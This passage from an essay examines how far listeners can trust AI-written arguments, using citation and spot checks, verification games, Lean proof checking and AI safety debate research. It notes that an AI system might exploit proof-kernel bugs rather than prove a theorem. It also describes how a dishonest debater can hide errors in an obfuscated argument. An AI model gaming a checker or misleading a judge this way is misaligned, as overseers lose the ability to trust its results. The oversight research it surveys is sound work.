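The listener may now have good reason to believe H, but mostly because the source believes it. Philosophers call this kind of evidence *testimony*, and it is how most people know the distance to the Sun. If the listener cannot tell good reasons from bad ones on this subject, the source's one-line verdict should persuade them almost as much as its ten-page argument. How much depends on how often the source has been right about similar questions.

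The listener needs to know how often the source endorses true claims and how often it endorses false ones, because a simple percentage of correct answers can mislead. Someone who declares every conspiracy theory false will be right about more than 90% of the theories that Costello and colleagues collected. But they would have said the same about any theory, true or false, so their verdict on a particular one has a likelihood ratio of 1.

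A feeling of trust also can't replace a record. In Study 1, participants' trust in AI rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale after the AI argued against a theory, and by 0.52 after it argued for one, even though the second group had heard more falsehoods. Participants who trusted AI more at the start were also easier to persuade in either direction, so trust did not help them follow the AI only when it was right.

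Records can differ greatly even between neighbouring questions in one field. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well AI models plan experiments in AI research. A model designed experiments for one of eight open-ended research problems, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with less computing power, by an estimated factor of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run. Its advice on which experiment to run next deserves to be taken seriously.

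Models do much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each group of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal 60% of the time, and almost all the models were within two standard deviations of guessing.

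Each pair has one preferred proposal and a guess is right half the time, so these percentages convert directly into side ratios. The researchers' 77% gives a ratio of 3.3, and Fable 5's 60% gives 1.5. So somebody with no view about two proposals should be about 60% confident in the one Fable 5 recommends, however well it argues. The margin of error on that 60% is about ten points either way, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 2.3. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

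The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also objects that neither side had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used little text for reasoning and could not search the web. More effort might improve both scores. The contrast with *TasteVal* is still striking, though the two tests used different models and different measures of success. This may be because a model can learn from an experiment's result but has to judge a proposal before anyone has tried it.

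Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of how well AI systems carry out tasks on their own. A score near chance means a side ratio of about 1, so a recommendation from either model should barely change a listener's belief. Both models could probably write a persuasive case for either proposal in a pair, and someone who knew only their results on the general tests would give that case too much weight.

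## Checking citations, facts and proofs

A listener who cannot fault an argument, and does not know why the source took its side, can still check its factual claims. If the source says that a drug trial found fewer heart attacks among patients who took the drug, the listener can find the trial and read the result. If this check confirms 95% of true claims of this kind and 5% of false ones, a claim that passes has a likelihood ratio of 19. The ratio does not depend on who made the claim, because the writing skill that can make a false claim sound right does not change what the trial found.

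That 19 applies to the claim about the trial, not directly to the conclusion that patients should take the drug. The source may have left out several trials that found no benefit, so the listener has to work out separately what a passed check implies about H.

### Three ways a citation can fail

Chatbots that search the web usually cite sources. A citation can fail because the cited work does not exist, does not support the claim, or supports the claim but is not typical of the evidence. A reader can check whether the work exists by following the link, whether it supports the claim by reading the relevant passage, and whether it is typical by looking at other research on the same question.

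How often citations support the claim depends heavily on the system and the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises several evaluations. In one called FACT, which checks whether the cited page backs the claim, accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In another, which used 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity, a search company, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) reports a wider range, 40% to 80%, from the DeepTRACE evaluation. Most of these systems have had successors, so the figures are a reason to check citations but not an estimate of any current chatbot's accuracy.

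A working link is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested whether citations from 14 models had working links, led to relevant pages and supported the claims. When the models searched more deeply, factual accuracy fell consistently, while the rates of working links and relevant pages stayed about the same. A reader who only checked that a few links worked and led to pages on the right topic would miss this decline.

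Even when a cited paper exists and says exactly what the source claims, its journal may have retracted it. A news report copied in the AI Incident Database describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. The answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. Weikuan Gu, one of the researchers, said the real problem is readers who never click through to the paper and so never see the retraction.

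A citation may be no evidence at all to readers who don't open it. If a chatbot attaches a link to almost every sentence, its false claims carry links about as often as its true ones, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An unopened citation is some evidence when whoever gave it expects somebody to open it and would suffer if it turned out to be wrong. That is often true of a scholar writing for rivals, but a private chat usually has only one reader.

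That reader also has very little time. In the second conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues, the median conversation lasted 5.7 minutes and the average conversation contained 12.6 substantive checkable claims, or about one every 27 seconds. Any serious checking would have to wait until afterward.

Testing whether the cited evidence is typical takes the most work, but it can also be the most informative check. Suppose researchers have published 20 trials of a drug, of which 16 would favour the drug if it works and 4 would if it doesn't. A source told to argue for the drug cites three favourable trials, and the listener confirms that all three exist and had the results the source claims. The source could have found three favourable trials whether or not the drug works, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

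One trial that the listener picks at random from the 17 the source left out is much better evidence than the three the source chose. If the drug works, 13 of the 17 are favourable, and if it does not, only 1 is. A favourable result is therefore 13 times as likely if the drug works as if it does not, and an unfavourable result is a quarter as likely (4 trials against 16).

To check whether a chatbot left out any trials, the listener needs a list that somebody else compiled, such as a systematic review or a trial register. Asking the same chatbot is a weaker test, because it may again be selective about which trials it mentions. *From Fluent to Verifiable* reports that the systems in DeepTRACE often gave strongly one-sided and overconfident answers to debate questions, where a listener most needs to see the evidence on both sides.

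### Spot checks

Checking a few claims at random can also show whether a source is arguing for the true or the false side, if sources make more false claims when they argue for something false. GPT-4o did so in the second study by Costello and colleagues, which allowed it to invent evidence. When it argued for a theory, which was nearly always the false side, 22.8% of its claims were false, compared with 4.5% when it argued against one.

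Take these as the error rates of a source on the false side and a source on the true side. If the source argues for H, a randomly chosen claim passes with probability 0.955 if H is true and 0.772 if H is false. One pass has a ratio of 0.955/0.772 = 1.24. Three passes have a ratio of 1.24 cubed, or 1.9, and twelve have a ratio of about 13. If the listener checks three claims and at least one fails, the ratio is

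(1 − 0.955³) / (1 − 0.772³) = 0.129 / 0.540 = 0.24.

The table gives these results for a listener who starts with a 20% belief in H and has learned nothing from the argument itself. The last two columns repeat the calculation for GPT-4o under a truth constraint, when 5.9% of its claims for a theory and 4.0% of its claims against one were false.

| Result of the random checks | Ratio, standard GPT-4o | Belief in H | Ratio, GPT-4o told to be accurate | Belief in H |
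|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three claims, all pass | 1.9 | 32% | 1.06 | 21% |
| Twelve claims, all pass | 13 | 76% | 1.3 | 24% |
| Three claims, at least one fails | 0.24 | 6% | 0.69 | 15% |

Twelve claims are nearly all the checkable claims in a typical conversation, so a listener who verified almost everything the constrained model said would still have only 24% confidence in H. The model had to tell the truth but could choose which facts to mention, and checking those facts cannot reveal what it left out. The listener would do better to spend the time on evidence that the source did not cite.

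An ordinary chatbot, which has no permission to invent evidence, is probably closer to the constrained model than to the standard one in that experiment. Spot checks work best on sources that lie freely. Gemini 3 Pro, which was allowed to invent evidence, made false claims 89% of the time when arguing for a theory. If its error rate on the true side were 4.5%, passing a single check would have a likelihood ratio of 8.4. But a source that expects spot checks has a reason to select favorable facts instead of lying, which makes the checks less informative.

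#### What the calculation assumes

Multiplying the ratios of several claims, like multiplying those of several arguments, assumes that they are independent given the source's side. In practice, false claims probably cluster in some conversations. Suppose a quarter of the conversations on the false side contain no false claims, and 30.4% of claims are false in the rest, which keeps the average at 22.8%. Three passes then have a ratio of 1.7, only slightly lower than before, but twelve have a ratio of 2.2 instead of 13. The first few checks are therefore the most valuable, because by the twelfth pass the listener has ruled out most sources that lie often, and further passes can't separate sources that mislead with true statements from honest ones.

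Some sources also make careless mistakes whichever side they argue. Suppose that a further 20% of otherwise correct claims, on both sides, fail the check because the model attached the wrong page. A pass still has a ratio of 1.24, because these mistakes reduce both pass rates by the same proportion. But a single failure now has a ratio of 0.62, compared with 0.20 without these mistakes. A bad citation from a source that often gets citations wrong is therefore only mild evidence against H, though the listener should still stop relying on that claim.

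The listener's own checks can also miss false claims. Costello and colleagues used an AI system with web access to score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and counted scores below 40 as false. A listener who caught only 70% of those false claims would get a ratio of 5.5 from twelve passes, even if the claims were independent. The 4.5% also comes from arguments against theories, so the calculation assumes that GPT-4o would be about as accurate when arguing for a true theory. The experiments were not designed to test that assumption.

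### Who should choose what to check

All these ratios hold only if the listener picks the claims at random. If the source picks them, it can offer only true ones. At the rates above, GPT-4o made about ten true claims in a typical conversation when arguing for a false theory. It could direct the listener to three of those every time, so three passes would have a ratio of 1.

Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, study a seller who can influence what a buyer checks. A product has several features, each good or bad, and the buyer has time to inspect only one before deciding. The seller knows which features are good and always wants a sale. The seller is free to lie but can name the best features, and the buyer can then inspect one of them.

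In Ball and Gao's numerical example, a product has four features, and the number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from zero to four. The product counts as good overall if at least three features are good. When the buyer picks a feature at random, it is good 87.5% of the time if the product is good overall and 25% of the time if it is not, a ratio of 3.5. When the seller names the single best feature, that feature is good every time if the product is good overall and two thirds of the time if it is not. The ratio drops to 1.5, and the chance of a sale rises from 50% to 80%.

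A buyer who understands this may still accept the seller's suggestion, depending on the price. Suppose each good feature is worth $100 to the buyer. At a price of $150, the buyer gains $80 on average by checking the feature the seller names, and $75 by picking one at random. A product with two good features is a bargain at that price, so the buyer doesn't need a demanding test. At $200, the average gain is only $40 from following the seller and $50 from picking at random. The suggestion is then worth following only if the seller names two features without ranking them and lets the buyer choose between them. Above about $233, even a list like that isn't worth following. Similarly, someone assessing an argument can let its source choose what to check when little depends on the answer or when H needs only modest support, but should choose for themselves when H would have to be well supported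 to be worth acting on.

#### What people do in the laboratory

In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) tested a similar situation with 192 people. In each of 30 rounds, a sender saw two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9. The hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11. The sender told a receiver what both cards were, truthfully or not. The receiver then saw one of the cards and accepted or rejected the hand. Senders earned a point whenever the receiver accepted, and receivers earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. In half the sessions the sender chose which card to show, and in the other half the receiver chose.

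When senders chose which card the receiver saw, they showed the higher one 96% of the time. Senders who had a bad hand with one card of 7 or more usually told the truth about that card and exaggerated the other enough to make the hand look good. They did so 79% of the time when they chose which card to show, and 61% when they did not.

A card that matched the claim was therefore much stronger evidence when the receiver had picked it. When a sender claimed a good hand and then picked the card, it contradicted the claim less than 4% of the time, so a match had a ratio of at most about 1.1. When the receiver picked the card, it contradicted the claim about 30% of the time. The published counts imply that, among hands senders had called good, the card matched the claim for about 94% of the good hands and 44% of the bad ones, a ratio of 2.1.

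Yet receivers made the right decision about equally often, 76.7% of the time when the sender chose the card and 78.2% when they chose it themselves, which was not a statistically significant difference. One likely reason is that there were only two cards. If a sender always shows the higher card, a receiver who sees a 6 knows that the other card is no higher and that the hand is probably bad. When a chatbot shows its best fact out of hundreds, the user learns much less about the rest.

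Receivers also often chose the wrong claim to check. They checked the higher of the two claimed numbers only 65% of the time. Given how senders behaved, receivers who always checked the higher claim, and accepted a hand only if that claim was true and the claimed total was at least 11, would have been right 83% of the time. Checking the lower claim instead would have reduced that to 75%. Although senders with one high card lied about the other, checking the higher claim worked better because almost three quarters of the bad hands had no card of 7 or more, so a sender who claimed one had to invent it. Also requiring the checked card to be at least 7 would have made receivers right 84.8% of the time, close to the best possible 85.3%. The economists Glazer and Rubinstein had already shown that this last rule is one of the best a receiver can commit to, even against senders who know it and try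 to exploit it.

#### When one check is enough

Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, prove that a single check can sometimes reveal everything. In their example, a firm wants to know a programmer's skill at mathematics and at coding but can test only one. The programmer knows both skill levels and wants the firm to think their sum is as high as possible.

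The firm asks the candidate to choose the *probability* of each test, and assumes he sets the probabilities in proportion to his skills. Suppose his true scores are 6 in mathematics and 3 in coding. If he is honest, he asks for the mathematics test with probability 2/3. The firm infers a 3 in coding if he scores 6 on the mathematics test, and a 6 in mathematics if he scores 3 on the coding test. Either way, it gets the correct total of 9.

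Suppose he instead pretends to be equally good at both and asks for even odds. Half the time he takes the mathematics test, scores 6, and the firm thinks his total is 12. The other half he takes the coding test, scores 3, and the firm thinks his total is 6. The average is 9, so he gains nothing. Any other split also gives an average of 9.

This works because the values of the two skills add up. It would fail if the candidate gained nothing from convincing the firm of one skill without the other. The firm would then have to test mathematics every time to deter candidates who cannot do it from claiming that they can, and test coding every time for the same reason, but it can give only one test. Carroll and Egorov show that, with two skills, a single check can reveal everything exactly when convincing the firm of both is worth no more to the candidate than the combined value of convincing it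 of each skill alone.

Arguments can have either structure. A case for moving to a city might list low rents, good schools and short commutes, each of which helps even if the others are false. In the firm's solution, the chance of testing a skill is proportional to its share of the claimed total. The listener can similarly check claims at random, with a higher chance of checking the important ones, so that a source runs the most risk by lying about the points that matter most.

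In other arguments, the conclusion depends on every step. If such an argument has five steps, one of them faked, a listener who checks one at random will miss the fake 80% of the time. The listener should check every step or, if that isn't possible, start with the one that looks weakest. An opponent who gains by finding the false step may be better at choosing which one to check than a listener who is new to the subject.

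Carroll and Egorov's result also depends on the candidate knowing his own skills and having something to lose. A language model can make a false claim without any sign that it is false, and it usually loses nothing when one user catches the mistake. The spot-check calculation only requires the error rates to differ between the two sides, which can happen whether or not the errors are deliberate, so it does not rely on such incentives.

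### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the most reliable check available. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes Lean as a programming language and *proof assistant*, a tool for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to verify. Mathematicians have built a large library of verified results for it, called Mathlib. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, explain that a small trusted program, the *kernel*, checks each proof, so nobody needs to trust the proof itself. The kernel applies the same rules to each step whether the proof comes from a careful professor, a student or an AI system that was guessing.

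A source's skill at persuasion therefore has no effect on whether the kernel accepts its proof. Selection also stops being a problem for the theorem itself, because no omitted fact could make a correctly proved theorem false. Langley explains in *We have proof automation now* (2026) that, in principle, once the statement is right, all that matters about the proof is that one exists.

Until recently, proofs of this kind took too much work for most purposes. Langley gives the example of seL4, a piece of verified software whose team spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. Language models now do much of this work, and Taylor says they have made it possible for mathematicians to verify their own papers. A formal proof keeps its value as evidence even when it is easy to produce, unlike a polished argument, because no amount of money or computing power will produce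 a valid proof of a false statement.

#### The mathematics that OpenAI released

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. The three failures were not independent, since a reader who trusted all three manuscripts would have been relying on the same error each time.

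Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and that the three OpenAI withdrew did not. The post, from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains what a reader must check before relying on such code. The most important check is whether the formal statement means the same thing as the theorem in the paper.

Its example of a mismatch is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* of at least 3. The two-line version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempt to prove it.

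The dangerous mistakes are those that make a statement easier to prove than the original. If somebody accidentally adds a condition that no number can meet, for example, the theorem no longer applies to any number and is trivial to prove. The kernel will correctly accept the proof, and a reader who looks only at the result will think that the original theorem has a proof. A mistake that makes a statement false is relatively safe, because no proof of it will pass.

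A Lean statement can also differ from a paper's headline result without anyone having made a mistake. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code verifies only a corollary from the same paper, not the conjecture itself.

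The strength of passing Lean code as evidence depends heavily on whether someone has read the formal statement. If a reader knows only that the code passes, and the paper's main theorem is false, the code must have proved something else, as it does in about 13% of the 290 papers. If that rate also applied to papers with false theorems, the ratio would be at most 1/0.13, or roughly 8. Once a reader confirms that the formal statement matches the theorem, the ratio is limited only by the kernel's reliability. According to the post, nobody had done these tests systematically for the OpenAI papers by mid-November, though it gives no reason to expect failures.

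A mathematician who knows Lean can usually check a short formal statement quickly. Other statements take much longer to check because they rely on definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to thousands of pages. Understanding the formal statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library. Xena's post says that its writer has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The post treats the existence of the proof as the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable because most random slips in such intricate definitions would have made the theorem false and impossible to prove.

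#### Checking the checker

The reader also has to know that someone ran the check and that the kernel works. Running the check can require a powerful computer. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and compiling it for the Xena post took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, after a smaller machine had failed.

Kernels can have bugs too. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's kernel, and links to two August 2026 reports on such bugs. An AI system under pressure to produce a proof might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Lean's developers responded by strengthening the official kernel and adding four others, and users can now run a proof through all of them with one command.

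Claude wrote one of the new kernels under close supervision, along with a proof that its rules are consistent if standard set theory is. The official kernel checked that proof. The software that turns the kernel's code into a running program might still have bugs, so the developers also made a version in Rust, a different programming language. De Moura thinks the two versions are very unlikely to share a bug. Assuming that errors are independent is much safer here than it was for twelve claims from one chatbot. If each of two checkers wrongly passed one bad proof in 10,000, and their errors were unrelated, both would pass only one in 100 million.

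A listener can rarely use this method on a whole argument. An economist might have a verified proof that a tax raises average income in a particular model, but the proof doesn't show that the real economy resembles the model closely enough for the result to apply. To judge that, the listener must still check facts about wages, prices and behaviour, and look for evidence that the economist left out.

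## Adding an opponent: what the theory of debate shows

An argument that has survived a capable opponent is usually better evidence than one that only the listener has examined, because the opponent may point out flaws the listener would miss.

The lay listener in the earlier examples finds no flaw in 95% of true cases and 90% of false ones, a survival ratio of 1.06. Suppose an opponent now answers every case. The opponent exposes 70% of the false cases that this listener would have missed, and also talks the listener out of 10% of the true ones. A case that survives both of them has a ratio of

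(0.95 × 0.90) / (0.90 × 0.30) = 3.2

which raises a belief of 20% to 44%. That is as much as the expert gained from reading the case alone.

All of the improvement comes from the opponent talking the listener out of 70% of the false cases but only 10% of the true ones. If the opponent could also talk the listener out of 70% of the true cases, the ratio would go back to 1.06. An opponent's skill is therefore useful only if it works better against false cases than against true ones. That depends partly on the rules of the *debate*, a procedure in which two sources argue for opposite answers before a judge.

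### Five facts and a majority

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) works out how much an opponent can add in a small example. The answer to a question depends on five facts, each of which favours either speaker 1 or speaker 2. That makes 32 equally likely combinations, and the speaker favoured by at least three facts is right. Both speakers know all five facts and the listener knows none. Each speaker wants to win whatever the truth is, but cannot lie and can only point to facts that favour their own side. The listener has time to hear only two facts.

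Suppose only speaker 1 talks, and they win by showing any two favourable facts. They can do this in all 16 combinations where they are right, but also in the 10 where they are wrong and exactly two facts favour them. A win therefore has a likelihood ratio of 16/10 = 1.6.

The listener can do better by announcing in advance which pairs of facts will count. If the facts are numbered 1 to 5, the listener can require speaker 1 to show either two of facts 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5. A speaker with three favourable facts always has such a pair. A speaker with only two has such a pair in 4 of the 10 possible combinations. The errors fall from 10 to 4 and the ratio rises to 4, although the listener still hears two facts from one interested party. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule for a single speaker makes fewer errors.

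Now suppose that speaker 1 shows one fact and speaker 2 replies with one. The listener again announces what will count:

| Fact that speaker 1 shows | Replies that defeat it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Under this rule, speaker 1 wins wrongly in two combinations, when only facts 1 and 2 favour them or only facts 3 and 4 do. They lose wrongly in one, when only facts 1, 3 and 5 favour them, because speaker 2 can answer fact 1 with fact 2 and either of the others with fact 4. Speaker 1 therefore wins in 15 of the 16 combinations where they are right and 2 of the 16 where they are wrong, a ratio of 7.5. Three errors is the fewest possible with two facts.

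The order of speaking matters too. If both speakers must choose a fact without seeing the other's choice, the best rule makes five errors on average, because each side is equally likely to win in 10 of the combinations.

| Rule | Average errors in 32 combinations | Ratio for a win by speaker 1 | Belief in speaker 1's side after a win | Belief after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker 1 shows any two facts | 10 | 1.6 | 62% | 0% |
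| Speaker 1 shows an approved pair | 4 | 4 | 80% | 0% |
| Both show one fact at the same time | 5 | 5.4 | 84% | 16% |
| Speaker 1 shows a fact, speaker 2 replies | 3 | 7.5 | 88% | 7% |

The simultaneous debate produces more errors than the best rule for one speaker, but a win for speaker 1 is better evidence in the debate, because only half of the debate's errors favour speaker 1, whereas all of the one-speaker rule's errors do.

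### Why an adequate reply depends on the point it answers

All five facts carry the same weight and none makes another more likely, yet fact 3 is a good answer to fact 2 but not to fact 1. This is because the listener also learns from a reply about the facts that speaker 2 did not show. The announced answer to fact 1 is fact 2. If speaker 2 replies with fact 3 instead, the listener can infer that fact 2 favours speaker 1. Speaker 1 is then right with probability 75%, compared with 20% if speaker 2 replies with fact 2.

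People seem to sense this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine defending the claim that education had improved in most capital cities. An opponent has shown that it got worse in Bangkok, and the students have time to name only one city where it improved: Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half of them chose Manila. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. Geography is irrelevant to the claim, but somebody who answers Bangkok with Cairo seems to admit that Manila would not have helped.

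Suppose one chatbot says that a drug prevents heart attacks, and an opposing chatbot replies only with an accurate point about the drug's price. The reader has some reason to think the opposing chatbot had no good answer to the claim about heart attacks.

The best rule is too odd for people to use in ordinary conversation. Glazer and Rubinstein also consider an easily stated rule, under which a speaker must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the Far East. This rule makes seven errors, more than the best rule for a single speaker, so adding an opponent does not automatically help. But in six of the seven, speaker 1 loses despite being right. A win under this rule therefore has a ratio of 10, the highest of all, while a loss is only weak evidence against speaker 1, with a ratio of 0.4. An argument that survives a very demanding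 procedure deserves a lot of credit, but many sound arguments will fail it.

A different kind of debate produces no errors. Speaker 1 asserts three facts without proving any, and speaker 2 wins by showing that one of the three is false. The listener has to check at most one fact. Speaker 1 can lie, but lying is pointless because speaker 2 knows all five facts and will expose the lie.

### When one interested source is enough

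A listener sometimes doesn't need an opponent to challenge the source. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies sources who can withhold facts but cannot misstate them. The paper's sophisticated listener knows what the source wants and which facts matter, and assumes the worst about anything left out.

*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) illustrates this with petrol. A seller of 89-octane petrol can truthfully say its octane content is "at least 70". If buyers take that to mean exactly 70, the seller does better by saying 89. Likewise, buyers should read "not more than 30% fat" as 30% fat. Every seller except the one with the worst product gains by being exact, so buyers learn the truth from a single biased source.

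This works if the source can prove any true claim, a condition that *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces to papers from 1981. It fails when the source might not have the evidence. In the earlier drug example, a company that could not afford a second trial looked the same as a company hiding a bad one. A language model may also leave out a fact because it does not know it, and a newcomer to a subject does not know which facts to expect.

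For listeners who cannot read silences in this way, Milgrom and Roberts find that competition helps if the sources' interests are sufficiently opposed, because at least one source will then want to reveal each important fact. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) gives a simple version, which we can apply to a listener who has to approve or reject a project. An advocate wants approval even for some projects that do slight harm. If only the advocate speaks, the listener can make mistakes only on those projects. Suppose an opponent who leans towards rejection also speaks. If the project is harmful, the opponent wants to show that it is, and if it is beneficial, the advocate does. The listener then always makes the right decision, provided that both sources can prove what they know.

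### Competition that hides information

Rivals are not necessarily opponents in this sense. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) describes two drug companies, each of which can publish either a full test of its own drug or nothing. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if it is more likely than not to work well.

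Each company sells to 25% of patients if neither publishes and to 34% if both do, because some of the cautious patients then buy. But a company that publishes alone sells to only 20% while its silent rival sells to 40%, because the test usually comes out badly and sends patients to the other drug. So each company is better off staying silent whatever the other does. Patients therefore learn nothing, although they would have learned everything if the companies had agreed to maximise their joint sales.

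If each company can also test the other's drug, each wants to publish its rival's results, and an outcome where patients learn everything becomes stable. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition is guaranteed to reveal at least as much as cooperation, whatever the sources want, only if each source could produce alone every more informative outcome that they could produce together.

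Asking two chatbots to argue opposite sides separately is a little like having each company report on its own product. The listener will probably learn more by giving each chatbot the other's case and asking what is wrong with it.

The theory also assumes that no source can drown out another with useless messages. A model that can write thousands of words a minute could easily do that, so strict length limits are worth having.

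### Debate between AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and one system's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

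"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison would cover beaches, weather, cost and much else, with objections to each point and answers to each objection. The debate follows only one chain of these arguments. If both debaters are strong, each will raise the points that most damage the other's case, so the result of that one chain is evidence about how the full comparison would turn out.

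Counting prime numbers shows how much work debate can save a judge. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 1,048,576, and how many of them are in the lower and upper halves of that range. The two counts must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half and gives a count for each part, and they repeat this until, after 20 splits, only one number is left. The judge checks whether that number is prime. The judge has done 20 additions and one primality test instead of about a million tests.

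Irving and colleagues ran a small test with images of handwritten digits, using a judge program that could see only six pixels of each image. With randomly chosen pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest program won on 88.9% of the images. That fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name its false digit in advance. A listener should therefore get both sources to state exactly what they are defending before they start. Neither program could fake a pixel, so the test did not cover fabricated evidence, which is the easiest kind of lie for a language model.

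The debaters in this proposal choose which answer to defend. If lies usually lose, training should lead both systems to give the true answer, and a user could then accept it without watching a debate. Successful training would therefore raise the model's side ratio. A listener who tells two chatbots to argue opposite sides doesn't get that benefit and has to rely on the survival ratio.

### Claims nobody can check, and opponents who make the same mistakes

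Glazer and Rubinstein's speakers cannot lie in the main analysis, and Milgrom and Roberts's sources can prove what they say, but AI systems often argue about things the listener cannot confirm. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin, because one says heads, the other says tails, and the judge learns nothing. A debate can narrow a dispute to a single claim, but the listener must still be able to check that claim, or at least judge it better than by guessing.

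The opponent also has to notice the error. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both debaters, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. But two copies of a model have the same knowledge and misunderstandings. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's terms, two perfectly correlated signals count as one.

The opponent in the earlier example exposed 70% of the false cases. If half of the false cases depend on a mistake that the model itself believes, a copy of the model would catch none of those and 70% of the rest, or 35% overall. The survival ratio would drop from 3.2 to 1.5, and a case that survived would raise a belief from 20% to 27%, instead of to 44%. A model from a different company would probably share fewer of the mistakes.

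### Obfuscated arguments

An opponent can also know that an argument is wrong but be unable to say where the error is. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* (2020), after testing debates between people on physics questions.

For example, two debaters might argue about whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors may take more computing power than either debater has. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that exactly one of these claims is false, but neither debater knows which one.

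Even if the judge could check ten of the ranges, all ten would pass 99% of the time if the number were composite and every time if it were prime. The ratio is therefore 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so the judge learns almost nothing from the case surviving an honest and capable opponent.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick. They were more worried about the physics questions they had been studying, because arguments of this kind seemed possible for all of them. The debater defends an answer with a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then defends that sub-claim in the same way, and so on. If the answer is wrong, the debater will eventually be relying on several plausible falsehoods, without needing to know which they are.

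The judge cannot reject arguments just for being long and complicated, because honest arguments can be long and complicated too. Barnes and Christiano give two honest physics arguments that reached 20 to 30 steps when only partly written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on individual steps, which is more than most people can manage. They conclude that we can trust an argument in such a debate only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion would be false only if many of its steps were false.

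A related weakness of the original theory is that it assumed an honest debater with practically unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest side can win with a realistic amount of computing power. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check, so they can no longer focus on one part and leave the rest unwritten.

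### Prover–estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) keep the zooming in but change who has to find the error. One debater, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true.

1. The prover says whether the original claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability for it.
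2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few sub-claims that together determine the answer.
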